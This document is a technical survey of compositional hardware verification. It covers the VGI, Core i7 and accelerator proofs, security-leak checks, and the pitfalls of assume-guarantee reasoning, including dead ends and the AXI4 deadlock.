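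In their Tomasulo proof, good modules helped only up to a certain circuit size. With four registers and four reservation stations, the circuit had 67 bits of memory. Their model checker, Mocha, ran out of space checking it whole but verified the largest piece, which had 35 bits. With eight of each, Qadeer reports, the largest piece had 70 bits, and Mocha ran out of space on that too.

### Comparing a fast circuit with a slow specification

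VGI added a timing problem. Its circuits work in both halves of the clock cycle, when the clock signal is high and when it is low, but the specification does the same work in a single step. For example, one bus carries an operand in the high half and the result in the low half.

The usual way to slow the specification to the circuit's pace is to let it stall, as in the Tomasulo proofs. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1999), in *Assume-guarantee refinement between different time scales*, instead compare the circuit with its specification only at chosen moments, called sampling instants. They define an operator, Sample, that treats everything the circuit does between consecutive sampling instants as a single step.

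Qadeer's thesis illustrates this with a circuit that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. A decision unit puts the numbers in increasing order and sends them to a subtraction unit, which returns the smaller number and the difference. An interface unit passes these back to the decision unit, until the numbers are equal or one of them is 1. In the specification, each pair of units has its own link, and a message takes one step. In the circuit, all three share a channel whose time comes in frames of six slots, two for each unit. If the decision unit sends 8 and 12, the channel carries:

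| Frame | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | | | 8 | 12 | | |
| n + 1 | | | | | 8 | 4 |

The specification has only two steps here: 8 and 12 go out, then 8 and 4 come back. Sampling once per frame makes the two descriptions comparable. A witness module collects the values from their slots and holds them until the frame ends, so they are available when the sample is taken.

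To check the subtraction unit alone, one must restrict its inputs. It works only if the smaller number comes first and if either both numbers arrive or neither does. The decision unit's specification provides this. But the numbers must also arrive in slots 3 and 4, and the specification contains no slots. If the proof restricted the channel only at sampling instants, anything could appear on it in between, and the subtraction unit would fail its check. The extended rule therefore takes a separate timing constraint, T, for each unit's inputs. In the form that the group used to divide VGI into processors, it is:

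```
Sample(Pᵢ ∥ Tᵢ)      refines  Qᵢ    for every processor i
P₁ ∥ … ∥ Pₙ          refines  T₁ ∥ … ∥ Tₙ
---------------------------------------------------------
Sample(P₁ ∥ … ∥ Pₙ)  refines  Q₁ ∥ … ∥ Qₙ
```

The general rule also allows the first premise to use neighbours' specifications, as the subtraction example requires. But a VGI processor needs only a timing constraint from the other processors, that its incoming signals change only while the clock is high. Every such signal is another processor's output, so we can establish the second premise by checking that each processor changes its outputs only while the clock is high, which is easy.

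### The VGI proof and the bugs

The assume-guarantee rule reduced the proof for a network of any number of processors to separate proofs about single processors. Since the processors are identical, these proofs differ only in how a program configures each processor. Each of three register pairs can serve as ordinary registers or as an input queue, and each of four output buses may or may not lead to another processor, which gives 2³ × 2⁴ = 128 configurations.

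One configuration still has about 800 bits, so the group applied the rule again inside the processor. The proof Qadeer sets out for one configuration works backwards along the data path, starting with the output queue. The queue neither loses nor duplicates data if three signals behave correctly: the result from the arithmetic unit, the signal that offers to send it, and the signal that stalls the pipeline. An abstraction module describes each signal, and further lemmas prove that the circuit conforms to the modules. None of the roughly 35 lemmas took more than a few minutes to check on a workstation. For nearly all of them, McMillan's symmetry argument reduced the 16-bit data to a single bit.

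It did not work for the lemma about the arithmetic unit, which the group never finished proving. Qadeer thought that tools made for circuits without memory would suit that lemma better. The VGI result therefore shows only that if the arithmetic unit computes correctly, the processor moves the right data to the right place.

The proof uncovered several bugs that the designers did not know of, although they were testing the chip at the same time. Qadeer describes three:

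- If a sender writes two values in a row, and the receiver waits one cycle and then reads twice in a row, the second read returns a wrong value.
- If the pipeline has just stopped waiting for an empty input queue and an attempt to send fails in that same cycle, the pipeline should stall again in the next cycle. It does not, and an instruction is lost.
- A particular interleaving of four sends and four reads, with a stall at one precise moment, destroys a result that is waiting to leave. The counterexample had ten steps.

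All three turned up in the proof about the output queue. The group first based its assumptions, the abstraction modules, on how the circuit produced the three signals. The circuit was wrong, so the modules were too weak for the queue's proof, and Mocha returned counterexamples. The group then ignored the circuit and based the modules on what the queue needed. Once the queue's proof succeeded, they redesigned the circuit to match the modules and verified the new logic. The whole effort took several people a few months.

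### Instruction-level models and interface checks

A processor's instruction set is a natural specification because it lists each instruction and its effect on the registers and memory visible to a programmer. An accelerator, a circuit that does one kind of computation for a processor, usually has no such list. In *Instruction-Level Abstraction (ILA)*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) supplied one by treating the commands at an accelerator's interface as its instructions. An instruction-level model defines the state that persists between commands, the condition that triggers each command, and how the command changes that state. Designers can replace one accelerator with another that fits the same model, just as they can swap processors that run the same instructions.

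*Compositional Verification Using a Formal Component and Interface Specification* (Xing, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses these models to check a design part by part. The engineer writes a model for each part and a refinement map, which relates the model's state to the RTL's and identifies the clock cycle in which each instruction finishes. A tool then generates one property per instruction, which holds if the model and the circuit, when started in matching states, are also in matching states when the instruction ends. One step of the model may correspond to many cycles of the circuit.

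As in VGI, comparing a part with its model only at the end of a step is not enough, because a neighbour can read the part's outputs at every cycle. Xing and colleagues address this with a standard handshake. The sender raises a signal called *valid* when it has data to send, the receiver raises *ready* when it can take the data, and the data moves only when both signals are high. Two extra checks on each part ensure that neither signal goes high before the instruction that should raise it has finished. Xing and colleagues sketch a proof that if every part passes these checks and refines its model, the connected circuits refine the connected models.

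They stress that this is not assume-guarantee reasoning. One convention covers every connection, so nobody has to work out what each part may assume about each neighbour. But the method applies only where parts communicate by such a handshake. Some assumptions were still needed, as the first of their six case studies shows. The times below are totals over the parts of each design.

| Design | Bits of memory | Proof time | Bugs found |
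|---|---|---|---|
| BaseJump link between two chips | 3,187 | 13 min | The sender could transmit invalid data |
| AXI on-chip communication | 775 | under 1 s | Both sides could change data before the receiver was ready; one side computed a read address from the wrong variable |
| 8051 microprocessor | 607 | 13 s | None reported |
| 8051 with an encryption accelerator | 2,373 | 47 min | None reported |
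| FlexASR processing element | 18,295 | 83 min | Wrong next state when there is no output |
| NVDLA convolution core | 200,833 | 51 min | None reported |

The BaseJump bug came from a missing requirement on external inputs, and adding an assumption about them fixed it. This design also provides the paper's main evidence that splitting the proof helps. A commercial model checker ran on the whole link for 24 hours without completing a proof, and only ruled out errors in the first 399 cycles. The comparison is only suggestive, because that run checked a single property, that no more data comes out than went in, while the split proof compared each half with its model.

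FlexASR is an accelerator for speech and language processing. The model checker took about four seconds to find a bug in which the core of FlexASR's processing element went to an idle state when it should have prepared for more work. The designers traced the bug to an unsafe optimisation by the synthesis tool that generated the RTL from higher-level code, so a review of the higher-level code alone could have missed it.

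NVDLA is Nvidia's open-source accelerator for running neural networks. In its convolution core, a sequencer feeds an array of multipliers, the array feeds an accumulator, and the accumulator signals the sequencer when it can send more. The sequencer has over 100,000 lines of RTL, while its model has 385 lines and its refinement map 139. These proofs involve far more memory than a VGI processor has, but they leave out arithmetic too. Xing and colleagues treat multiplication as an uninterpreted function, so the proof assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. It shows that the right numbers reach the multiplier at the right time, but it would also succeed if the multiplier gave wrong results, as long as it always gave the same result for the same inputs.

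### Relying on the models

Once a model exists, other proofs can use it in place of the circuit. A compiler for machine-learning programs may replace a piece of code, such as a multiplication of inputs by a weight matrix, with a series of commands to an accelerator. In *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026) use FlexASR's instruction-level model to prove that such a replacement computes the same result as the original code. Their hardest case combined the code and its replacement into one program with 29 loops, nested up to seven deep. A person guided the rewriting that lined up the loops, and a solver then verified a reduced version in 104 seconds. Each proof holds for one set of sizes, and the proofs do not cover rounding errors because FlexASR's special number format is again uninterpreted.

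Such a proof is only as reliable as the model, and people make mistakes when writing models. In *TensorLift*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) automatically extracted a specification of Gemmini, an open-source accelerator, from its RTL and compared it with a published handwritten one. The circuit has three separate sets of settings for loading data, but the handwritten specification had one shared set. The handwritten specification would therefore give wrong results for a program that loads two matrices with different memory layouts, as large matrix multiplications often do. It also left out two hardware features used in image processing, but it was written to drive a simulator, so some omissions may have been deliberate.

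Gao and colleagues proved that their description of one processing element matches the circuit for all 2⁶⁰ inputs. The proof took about 25 milliseconds, and it covers the whole 16 × 16 array because the elements are identical. For the two image-processing features, they only compared results with a simulator.

Extracting a specification from a circuit avoids human writing errors but copies any errors in the circuit. If such a tool had extracted the FlexASR core's specification, it would have included the core's wrong move to the idle state, and the circuit would have passed every check against it. The VGI group had encountered a milder form of this problem when they based their first abstraction modules on the faulty circuit, but the output queue's independent requirements exposed the faults.

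## Intel's Core i7: proof instead of testing for one part of a processor

While the VGI group worked on its proofs, the chip's designers kept testing, but an Intel team later gave up most of the testing for one part of the Core i7. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team made proof the main check on the execution cluster, the part that does the processor's computations. The cluster carries out more than 2,700 different microinstructions, the small steps into which the processor translates a program. The work took about twenty person-years. Five to eight people worked on it at any one time, about as many as Intel would normally assign to testing a cluster, or slightly more.

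In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The error led to a $475 million charge against Intel's earnings, according to O'Leary (2016) in *Chips with Confidence*. Testing can't rule out such errors, because an instruction with two 80-bit operands has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. From the Pentium 4 onwards, Intel's product teams proved the floating-point arithmetic of their processors correct, but usually in addition to full testing.

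Kaivola and colleagues explain why that arrangement made proof seem hardly worth the effort. Thorough testing finds most of the bugs first, so even a laborious proof finds only a few more. Testers also can't skip whatever a proof has covered. In coverage-driven testing, they list every interesting situation they can think of and run random inputs until most of those situations have occurred. They hope to hit the situations they didn't think of along the way, so a shorter list would weaken the whole search. For the Core i7's execution cluster, the team kept the early basic tests and some stress tests but dropped coverage-driven testing entirely.

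### Units, clusters and the full chip

The Core i7 has several cores, and each core has four clusters:

- The front-end cluster fetches instructions and translates them into microinstructions.
- The out-of-order cluster decides when each microinstruction can run, the job that Tomasulo's algorithm does.
- The execution cluster computes the results.
- The memory cluster handles loads and stores.

The RTL of one cluster is usually a few hundred thousand lines long. The execution cluster has six units, for integers, packed integers (several small numbers side by side), floating-point numbers, addresses, jumps and the connection to memory.

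Intel's earlier proofs had dealt with single units. The Pentium 4 team moved up to the cluster because it is the lowest level with clean, well-documented interfaces. If an interface is undocumented, the verifier has to infer the assumption about it from the neighbouring unit's RTL, which designers may soon rewrite. Some boundaries between units are also hard to locate. In the Core i7, for example, the memory interface unit shared logic with the bypass network, which sends new results straight to the instructions that need them. Ordinary tests also ran on clusters, so the proof and testing groups could compare what they had covered.

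SemiWiki reports a talk that favours covering each block completely first and then extending the proofs to clusters as far as possible, because assumptions about a block's interface should be easier to write and verify. Starting with a whole cluster requires fewer contracts, but the circuit is then far too large for a model checker to explore.

### Symbolic simulation

The Intel team used symbolic simulation instead. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, illustrate it with a small arithmetic circuit that performs an eight-bit OR in two clock cycles. (Each output bit is 1 if either of the matching input bits is 1.) An ordinary simulator would need 2¹⁶ = 65,536 runs to cover every pair of operands, but a symbolic simulator needs one:

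1. At the tick when the operation starts, the verifier sets the control signals to the code for OR. Each data bit receives a name, such as a₀ or b₀, instead of a value.
2. Everything else, including the circuit's initial memory, receives the value X, for "unknown".
3. The simulator works through the gates tick by tick. A gate may output a formula, such as a₀ OR b₀. An AND gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, because the unknown value makes no difference, but with inputs 1 and X it outputs X.
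4. Two ticks later, the simulator compares the formulas on the output wires with those in the specification.

If the formulas agree, the operation is correct for all operands. It is also correct regardless of what the circuit did before and what else it is doing, because the run left both unknown.

The main obstacle is the size of the formulas. To keep them small, the verifier can use X, meaning "unknown", in place of any signal that shouldn't affect the result. This is safe because a result that is correct when the signal is unknown is correct whether the signal is 0 or 1. If the signal does affect the result, an X reaches the output and the check fails.

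Most microinstructions needed only one such run. Multiplication needed more, because its formulas grow exponentially with the width of the numbers. O’Leary shows how Intel splits a circuit that computes A × B + C. An encoder turns B into a series of digits BE[n], a second stage multiplies A by each digit, a third adds up the partial products PP[n], and a fourth adds C:

```
B      =  Σ BE[n] × 2^(kn)
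PP[n]  =  A × BE[n]
P      =  Σ PP[n] × 2^(kn)
R      =  P + C
```

Symbolic simulation checks the circuit's stages at the bit level. A theorem prover then connects the bits to ordinary integers and combines the four equations into R = A × B + C. Intel's proofs therefore cover the arithmetic that the VGI and NVDLA proofs left out.

### Invariants written by hand

A run that starts from an unknown state also covers states the circuit can never reach. Suppose two control bits choose which of two units may drive a shared wire, and the real circuit never sets both to 1. The symbolic run includes the case where both are 1, so the check fails. The verifier then has to assume they are never both 1, and prove this separately.

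Kaivola and colleagues therefore proved two statements for each microinstruction:

```
D ∧ DE ∧ DI      ⇒  result = spec(operation, operands)
D ∧ DE ∧ I ∧ IE  ⇒  DI
```

D stands for the basic conditions of the operation, DE for its assumptions about signals from other clusters, and DI for its assumptions about the inside of its own cluster. I is an invariant for the whole cluster, and IE stands for the invariant's assumptions about the outside. The team then had to prove that I is an inductive invariant.

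IC3 searches for such invariants automatically, but for the Core i7, people wrote the invariant. They often had to strengthen a true statement before they could prove that every clock tick preserves it. For example, if the two control bits are copies of two earlier bits, the person writing the invariant must add that the earlier bits are never both 1 either, and so on back to the inputs.

The Core i7's invariant had about 800 parts, mainly because of clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock in idle parts of the circuit. If every clock ran all the time, a restriction on the inputs would pass down the pipeline by itself, one stage per tick. While a clock is stopped, the memory elements it drives keep their old values, and the verifier has to prove that those values obey the restriction too. McMillan's proofs needed no such invariant, but his checks involved only a few dozen bits.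 Kaivola and colleagues call this part of the work a black art, as Qadeer does.

### Testing what the proofs assumed

The conditions DE and IE depend on other clusters. A simplified circuit in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* (Kaivola and Bar Kama, 2022) shows why such conditions are necessary. Addition takes one cycle, multiplication takes two, and both use the same output wires. If a multiplication starts at tick t−1 and an addition at tick t, both results arrive at tick t+1. The proof about addition therefore assumes that no multiplication started one tick earlier. In a real processor, the out-of-order cluster is responsible for following such a rule.

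The basic rule of assume-guarantee reasoning would require a proof that the out-of-order cluster satisfies this assumption, but Kaivola and colleagues tested it instead. A program translated every assumption about the execution cluster's surroundings into a checker, which is code that monitors the relevant signals during a simulation and reports any violation. The checkers ran inside the full-chip simulations that Intel was already running. In those simulations, the signals came from the RTL of the other clusters rather than from a verifier's description of them.

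A violation could mean a neighbouring cluster had a bug, or that the assumption was too strict and the neighbour was behaving legitimately. An assumption that is too strict is dangerous because it may exclude the runs in which the cluster fails. This was a real risk because whenever a proof failed, the team refined the specification or added assumptions until it succeeded or they had found a design error. The checkers exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too strict, which the team then corrected. Kaivola and colleagues found this extremely useful, though they don't say how many there were. They add that checkers for scheduling assumptions can also expose errors in microcode, the processor's built-in programs, such as when one instruction reads a register before an earlier one has finished updating it.

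Still, a checker can only report a violation that occurs in a simulated run. The full-chip simulation ran at two or three clock cycles per second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation done on a large server farm before manufacture covered at most a few minutes of one real processor's running time. It could have missed an assumption that failed only in rare circumstances, so the proof for the execution cluster depended on assumptions that had been tested but not proved.

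The design also kept changing during the project, so the team reran a representative selection of proofs every night and all of them every week. This took a fraction of the computing that a simulation-based test suite would have needed.

### Five bugs that the proofs missed

Three bugs got through to manufactured chips, and Intel had to fix them before the processor was ready for sale.

**An incomplete specification.** When a result from the packed-integer unit went directly to an instruction that stores a floating-point number, the cluster signalled an event incorrectly if the data represented negative infinity. The specification of the store treated this signal as a "don't care", so any value was acceptable and the proof succeeded despite the error.

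Each core runs two threads, or streams of instructions, and one bit per thread records whether its code is in 64-bit mode. If both threads broadcast their bits at the same moment, the circuit stored one thread's value for both and lost the other. Nobody verified this logic by proof until after tape-out, when the design goes to the factory.

One bug came from an error in the protocol agreed between the execution cluster and the memory cluster. When some loads of segment descriptors, the table entries that describe regions of memory, crossed the edge of the valid address range, the processor reported a general protection fault instead of a stack-segment fault. The execution cluster had followed the protocol correctly.

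Better proofs about the execution cluster alone would not have found the third bug, because the processor could report the wrong fault even if both clusters satisfied their contracts. Finding it by proof would have required showing that the clusters' contracts together imply the behavior the instruction set specifies. Intel relied on full-chip simulation to check that, and it missed this case.

Full-chip tests caught two other bugs that the proofs had missed. In one, the circuit flagged an exact result as inexact. The RTL and the formal specification had both inherited material from an earlier project and lacked a change that the designers had intended, so the proof compared two descriptions with the same mistake. In the other, reading certain built-in constants corrupted the result of the next comparison. A proof about the control logic would have found this, but the team had not done it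 yet.

Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five bugs to incorrect specifications and two to late work, and conclude that none was due to a failure of their methodology. That is a generous count, since writing the specifications was a large part of the method. The formal specifications were not mechanically linked to the testers' reference model. The team thought that comparing the two automatically would probably have revealed at least two of the three specification errors, and began looking for ways to link the two.

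Even so, no cluster had fewer bugs reach silicon than the execution cluster, though Kaivola and colleagues don't give the other clusters' figures. The execution cluster was also an unusually good candidate for proof. Most of its operations pass through a pipeline in a fixed number of steps, Intel's manuals describe in detail what the instructions should compute, and the team could reuse a decade of earlier proofs. The low count is good evidence that proof can replace testing in similar clusters, but only weak evidence that it can do so for scheduling or memory.

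### Correct results that leak data

"Don't care" entries in a specification can also hide a security problem. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which became public in 2018, recover secret data from the side effects of work that a processor starts and then cancels. In response, Bar Kama and Kaivola re-examined an execution cluster that already had functional proofs, and found several ways an operation could output data left behind by an earlier one.

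In their example, a 16-bit operation has the operand 215A (in hexadecimal). An eight-bit operation follows and produces a correct result in the lower half of the output. Because it doesn't use the upper half, clock gating stops the clock there, and the old value 21 remains and is output with the new result. The specification allows any value in the upper half, so the functional proof succeeds. But if the first operation belonged to another program, that program's data has leaked.

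A contract about results cannot exclude this kind of leak, because where the specification allows any value, it also allows someone else's secret. A single run cannot reveal the leak either, since the value 21 might have come from anywhere. To detect it, one must compare two runs in which the second operation has the same operands but the first has different ones. If the second operation's output differs between the runs, it depends on the earlier data. A contract accepts or rejects each run by itself, so it cannot express this comparison unless two copies of the circuit run side by side, as in the Agentic-IC3 example. Only a specification that determines every bit of the result from the operands automatically rules out leaks through the result.

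Symbolic simulation is another way to make the comparison, because every named value can be traced to a particular signal and time. Bar Kama and Kaivola required that the formula for a result contain only the names of that operation's own operands, and no X. They could check this without deciding what the undefined bits should be. The simulation also covers impossible states, so a stray name or an X might not indicate a real error. An engineer had to trace it back through the circuit.

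The cluster had about 5,000 legal operations, of which about 2,000 used the output wires in question:

| Result of the check | Share of the 2,000 operations |
|---|---|
| Specification fixes the whole result | 89.4% |
| Result partly or wholly undefined, but no foreign data in it | 8.4% |
| Result partly or wholly undefined, and possibly contains foreign data | 2.2% |

The first real leak turned up within a month, and the whole effort took about two months. Ordinary simulation could reproduce the leaks once the engineers knew where to look. The check was possible only because the proofs already included the power-saving logic. Early in a project, verifiers let all clocks run to simplify their work. New data then overwrites the old at every tick, which hides this kind of leak. The study did not cover the bypass network.

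The most reliable fix is to define the undefined bits, for example as zero, because the functional proof then covers them. Designers can also run the clock for one more cycle to clear the old data. If neither is possible, microcode can be written to avoid using the operation in a way that an attacker could exploit. This fix relies on an assumption about the microcode, which a later update might break. Intel dealt with the leaks during the design project, and Bar Kama and Kaivola report that the leaks cause no security violation visible to users of the finished product.

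A comparable flaw did reach AMD's customers. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33582 · Amd · Amd Cpus* (2026), a local attacker could recover the operands of earlier floating-point divisions, including those of other threads. AMD considers the practical risk limited, partly because privileged code seldom uses floating-point numbers. Outside researchers found the flaw with a black-box tool, which needs no access to the RTL.

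### Industrial practice since then

Proof remained Intel's standard way of checking execution clusters. By 2016, according to O'Leary, the specifications and scripts exceeded a million lines, and the effort of verifying a design mattered less than the effort of reverifying it after each change. O'Leary also thought the work of describing a component's surroundings was limiting the spread of formal methods.

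Where possible, Intel's verifiers now avoid splitting an operation into stages. Kaivola and Bar Kama describe a program that works backwards from a result to find which signals can affect it and at which ticks, then sets everything else to X. They used it to verify all arithmetic on a new 16-bit floating-point format without splitting any operation. This reduced the work for the combined multiply-and-add operation from several quarters to a couple of weeks. The verification also exposed a rounding bug in which the circuit returned zero when an exact result just below the smallest normal number should have rounded up to that number.

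Verifiers outside Intel have also worked on the problem of private specifications. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) describes a proof about a small processor with built-in memory protection. A compiler translates the authoritative definition of the instruction set into a specification that the verification tool can use. This removes one source of mistakes, but engineers still had to write the invariants by hand. To make symbolic reasoning easier to adopt, *Forbench* (2026) adds it to the kind of testbench that engineers already write.

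In firmware, the low-level software that runs directly on the hardware, Intel has begun to prove the kind of assumptions that the Core i7 team could only test. *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026) describes work on a module that isolates virtual machines from the rest of a server. Setting up a protected machine takes a sequence of calls that create it, configure its encryption key, add memory pages and initialise it. Intel and Princeton researchers first proved each function correct under an assumption about the state in which it starts. They then replaced each function's code with its contract and checked whole sequences, where they had to prove each assumption. All eight sequences, which use 25 functions between them, passed. With the full code in place, the check of every sequence exceeded the two-hour limit.

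## A buffer and a bus: how separate proofs missed real bugs

The Core i7 proofs were weakest where they relied on assumptions that Intel had only tested. Proving every assumption removes that weakness, but the combined result can still be wrong. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* (2015) describes two cases, simplified from real designs, in which each block passes its own check and the system still has a bug. The paper is by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, who worked at Nvidia, Ikanos and Oski Technology, a company that specialised in formal verification.

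### The everyday method

To check two neighbouring blocks, A and B, the engineers attach a monitor to the wires between them. The monitor is a small extra module that contains all the interface properties and has no effect on the design. Each property's name begins with the name of the block that must guarantee it. To check A, the tool removes B, lets the signals from B take any value, and tries to prove the A properties while assuming the B properties. To check B, it does the reverse. The engineers write each property only once, and writing the properties down often turns an informal understanding between two designers into a precise contract.

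If both checks pass, the engineers conclude that all the properties hold in the joined system. When a tool can only rule out failures within a certain number of ticks, the conclusion covers only as many ticks as the shorter check.

Written as a rule, the method is:

```
on A:  if the B properties hold at every tick, so do the A properties
on B:  if the A properties hold at every tick, so do the B properties
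----------------------------------------------------------------------
all the properties hold at every tick
```

McMillan's circular rule for safety properties limits each assumption to the ticks up to the one being checked. This rule has no such limit and is unsound if taken literally. A run that violates both an A property and a B property breaks the assumption of each check, so neither check catches it.

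The method usually works for safety properties anyway, because of how model checkers search. A checker looks for a finite run that ends at the tick where the property fails. If the assumptions have held up to that tick, the checker reports a counterexample, regardless of what might happen later. In effect, it assumes the neighbour's properties only up to the current tick, as McMillan's rule requires.

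Agarwal and colleagues explain why engineers prefer this method to McMillan's rule. His rule requires engineers to order the properties, and that order is a burden to choose and maintain when there are many. Its conditions are also awkward to write in SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA), the language most chip designers use for properties. The obvious translation restarts the "up to t" condition at every tick, but the rule needs it to start only at the first tick.

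### A bug that the tool throws away

In the first case, block A sends packets to block B, which stores them in an eight-entry queue and later passes them on. A raises the signal *push* when it sends a packet, and B raises *pop* when a packet leaves the queue. The monitor counts the packets in the queue with a four-bit counter, *ctr*, which can hold values from 0 to 15:

```
next ctr         =  ctr + push − pop
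A_no_overflow:      ctr + push ≤ 8
B_no_underflow:     pop ≤ ctr
```

Suppose B has a bug. It sometimes raises *pop* when the queue is empty, but only if no packet arrives at the same tick. The check on B, which assumes A_no_overflow, then goes as follows:

1. At tick t, *ctr* is 0, *push* is 0 and B raises *pop*. B_no_underflow requires 1 ≤ 0, so it fails.
2. The counter should go down to −1, but four bits cannot hold a negative number here, so it wraps around to 15.
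3. At tick t+1, the assumption requires 15 + *push* ≤ 8. Neither value of *push* satisfies this, so the run has no legal next step.

A dead end is a state from which no run can continue without breaking an assumption. Some tools discard runs that end in one, by default or as an option. Every run that shows this bug ends in a dead end, so these tools discard them all and report B_no_underflow as proved. The check on A also passes, because it assumes that B never causes an underflow.

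The induction over time is no longer valid. A proof about B at tick t may assume that A behaves correctly up to tick t, but by discarding these runs the tool also assumes that A behaves correctly at tick t+1. A could not have done so, because B's mistake had already corrupted the counter.

Discarding dead ends is useful because an assumption can fail later than the input it is meant to rule out. Suppose an input must never keep the same value for three ticks in a row. Engineers often express this with a small state machine that enters an error state one tick after the third equal value, and assume that the machine is never in that state. If the inputs are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and an assertion fails at the fifth tick, no assumption has failed yet, so a tool that keeps dead ends will report a counterexample that the engineer meant to exclude.

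The SystemVerilog standard of the time did not specify how tools should handle dead ends, and Agarwal and colleagues found that commercial tools differed. Some kept all dead ends by default. Others discarded them, but some of those discarded only the dead ends they could detect within a step.

The remedy is to write the assumption differently:

```
A_no_overflow:      if ctr = 8, then push = 0
```

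This means the same as before for counts from 0 to 8. It differs only for counts from 9 to 15, which the counter can reach only after something has gone wrong. When the counter wraps around to 15, either value of *push* is now legal, so the run continues and the tool reports the bug whatever its setting. The input example can be fixed in a similar way, by assuming that after two equal values the next one is different. This takes more code, but it leaves at least one legal input in every state.

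Amla, Emerson and colleagues had already stated the general condition in *Assume-Guarantee Based Compositional Reasoning for Synchronous Timing Diagrams* (2001). Under their rule, a specification may replace a neighbour only if it has a matching step for every step the remaining block can take. The original A_no_overflow fails this condition for B because it has no legal continuation after the false *pop*.

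### Finding dead ends

Dead ends are easy to overlook when reading an assumption. *The Role of Coverage in Formal Verification, Part 2* (TeamVerify, 2011), a post from the tool vendor Cadence, gives an example with two input signals, *a* and *b*. When *a* goes high, it should stay high for one to five more ticks and then go low as *b* goes high. One faulty version of the assumption applies this requirement at every tick when *a* is high, not just when *a* goes from low to high. After each high tick, *a* must then stay high for at least one more, so it can never go low. But it must also go low within six ticks of going high. Every run in which *a* goes high therefore reaches a dead end, and only runs in which *a* stays low can continue for ever.

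Cadence's tool checked for contradictory assumptions, but this version passed because some legal runs remained. A simulation then ran into the dead end, and the tool listed the assumption that caused it. But a simulation can only report the dead ends it happens to reach, so Agarwal and colleagues wanted tools that would either show that there are no dead ends or return a run that leads to one.

The open-source tool SBY has a check with a similar gap. According to YosysHQ's *Interpreting results FAQS*, one of SBY's engines can confirm that at least one run of each length obeys all the assumptions. If this check fails, the assumptions are too strict, but they may be too strict even if it passes. It would pass in the buffer example, because many runs never trigger B's bug. Tools still differ in how they treat the ticks after a failure. The SBY manual by YosysHQ (2026) describes an option to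 enforce the assumptions in any ticks the tool adds to the end of a counterexample, but some engines always enforce them and others may not support the option.

### Zero-delay loops between properties

McMillan's order of properties also ensures that every circle of assumptions includes a delay of at least one tick. The everyday method has no such order. If the wires of two blocks form a loop with no memory element, all the tools report it, but they don't report a loop that runs partly through the properties.

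Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which A drives a wire f and B copies f to a wire g without delay. There are three properties:

- A keeps f at 1.
- B keeps g at 1.
- B ensures that if f is 0, then g is 0.

The check on B passes because g copies f and the check assumes that f is 1. The check on A assumes both of B's properties, that g copies f and that g is 1, so f must be 1. This argument uses no information about A, so both checks pass even if A sets f to 0 at some later tick, which makes g 0 as well. The tools detect no loop because they track only the wire from f to g, and the link back from g to f is an assumption.

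### The AXI4 deadlock

The other case involves liveness. AXI4 is a standard by the chip designer Arm for connecting blocks on a chip. One block, the master, sends read and write requests, and another, the slave, answers them. Write responses and read data travel back on separate channels. On each channel the slave raises *valid* when it has something to send, and the master raises *ready* to accept it. A write response is a single item, but read data can come in several parts. To keep the example small, Agarwal and colleagues allow at most two. They want to prove two properties:

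- **M**, for the master: if a write response is waiting, the master eventually accepts it.
- **S**, for the slave: if the master has accepted the first part of a read answer, the slave eventually sends the last part.

The standard allows the two channels to work independently, but a designer can save space by putting both kinds of answer through one queue. In this system both blocks do that, and each queue has two entries. The master processes answers in order of arrival and cannot remove a read answer until it is complete. Suppose the slave sends the first part of a read answer R1, then the write responses B1 and B2, then the last part of R1. The queues fill up like this:

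| Block | Front of queue | Back of queue |
|---|---|---|
| Master | R1, first part | B1 |
| Slave | B2 | R1, last part |

The master will not accept B2 until it has the last part of R1, but the slave cannot send the last part of R1 until the master accepts B2, so both wait forever. Separate queues in either block would prevent the deadlock, so it is hard to say which block has the bug.

A model checker that examines both blocks together finds the deadlock, and both M and S fail. But the real blocks were large and designed by different people, so they needed separate proofs. With the everyday method, both proofs succeed. The master refuses B2 only while the last part of R1 is missing, and the check assumes that this part eventually arrives, so M holds. The slave holds back that part only while B2 is waiting, and the check assumes that the master eventually accepts B2, so S holds. The deadlocked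 run violates both properties, so each check's assumption excludes it.

The search for a finite counterexample prevents this with safety properties. But M and S are liveness properties, so only an infinite run can refute them, and the checker requires the assumptions to hold throughout that run. Neither M nor S has definitely failed at any tick, so neither block fails first.

Amla and colleagues keep a rule of this simple form but add a check so that it is sound for liveness. The engineer must show that one of the blocks, relying only on safety properties of the system, satisfies at least one of the two liveness properties in every run. One is enough because each implies the other. This check would rightly fail for the AXI4 system, because the deadlocked run is possible for both blocks and satisfies neither property.

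### What McMillan's rule does with the deadlock

McMillan recovered the induction by attaching each liveness property to the tick when the waiting begins. "M holds at t" then means that if a write response is waiting at tick t, the master eventually accepts it. In a complete infinite run, this is either true or false for each t. If it is ever false, there is a first t where it fails, though nobody watching the circuit at that tick could tell.

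The approach works well when operations wait only for operations that started earlier. In the Tomasulo unit, an instruction's operands come from instructions that entered before it. To prove that an instruction entering at tick t eventually gets its operands, McMillan assumed that instructions that entered by tick t−1 eventually produce results. To prove that an instruction produces a result, he assumed that its operands arrive. The proof covers units of any size. It needed five checks, the largest with 20 bits of memory, and took 3.2 seconds.

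In the AXI4 system, the master accepts the first part of R1 before B2 is waiting. S is already false at that tick, because the last part will never come, but M stays true until B2 starts to wait. A proof of S at tick t would therefore have to assume M at a later tick, which the rule does not permit.

Agarwal and colleagues confirmed this by trying the strongest assumptions that the rule allows:

```
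M and S up to t−1                imply   S at t
M and S up to t−1, and M at t,   imply   S at t
```

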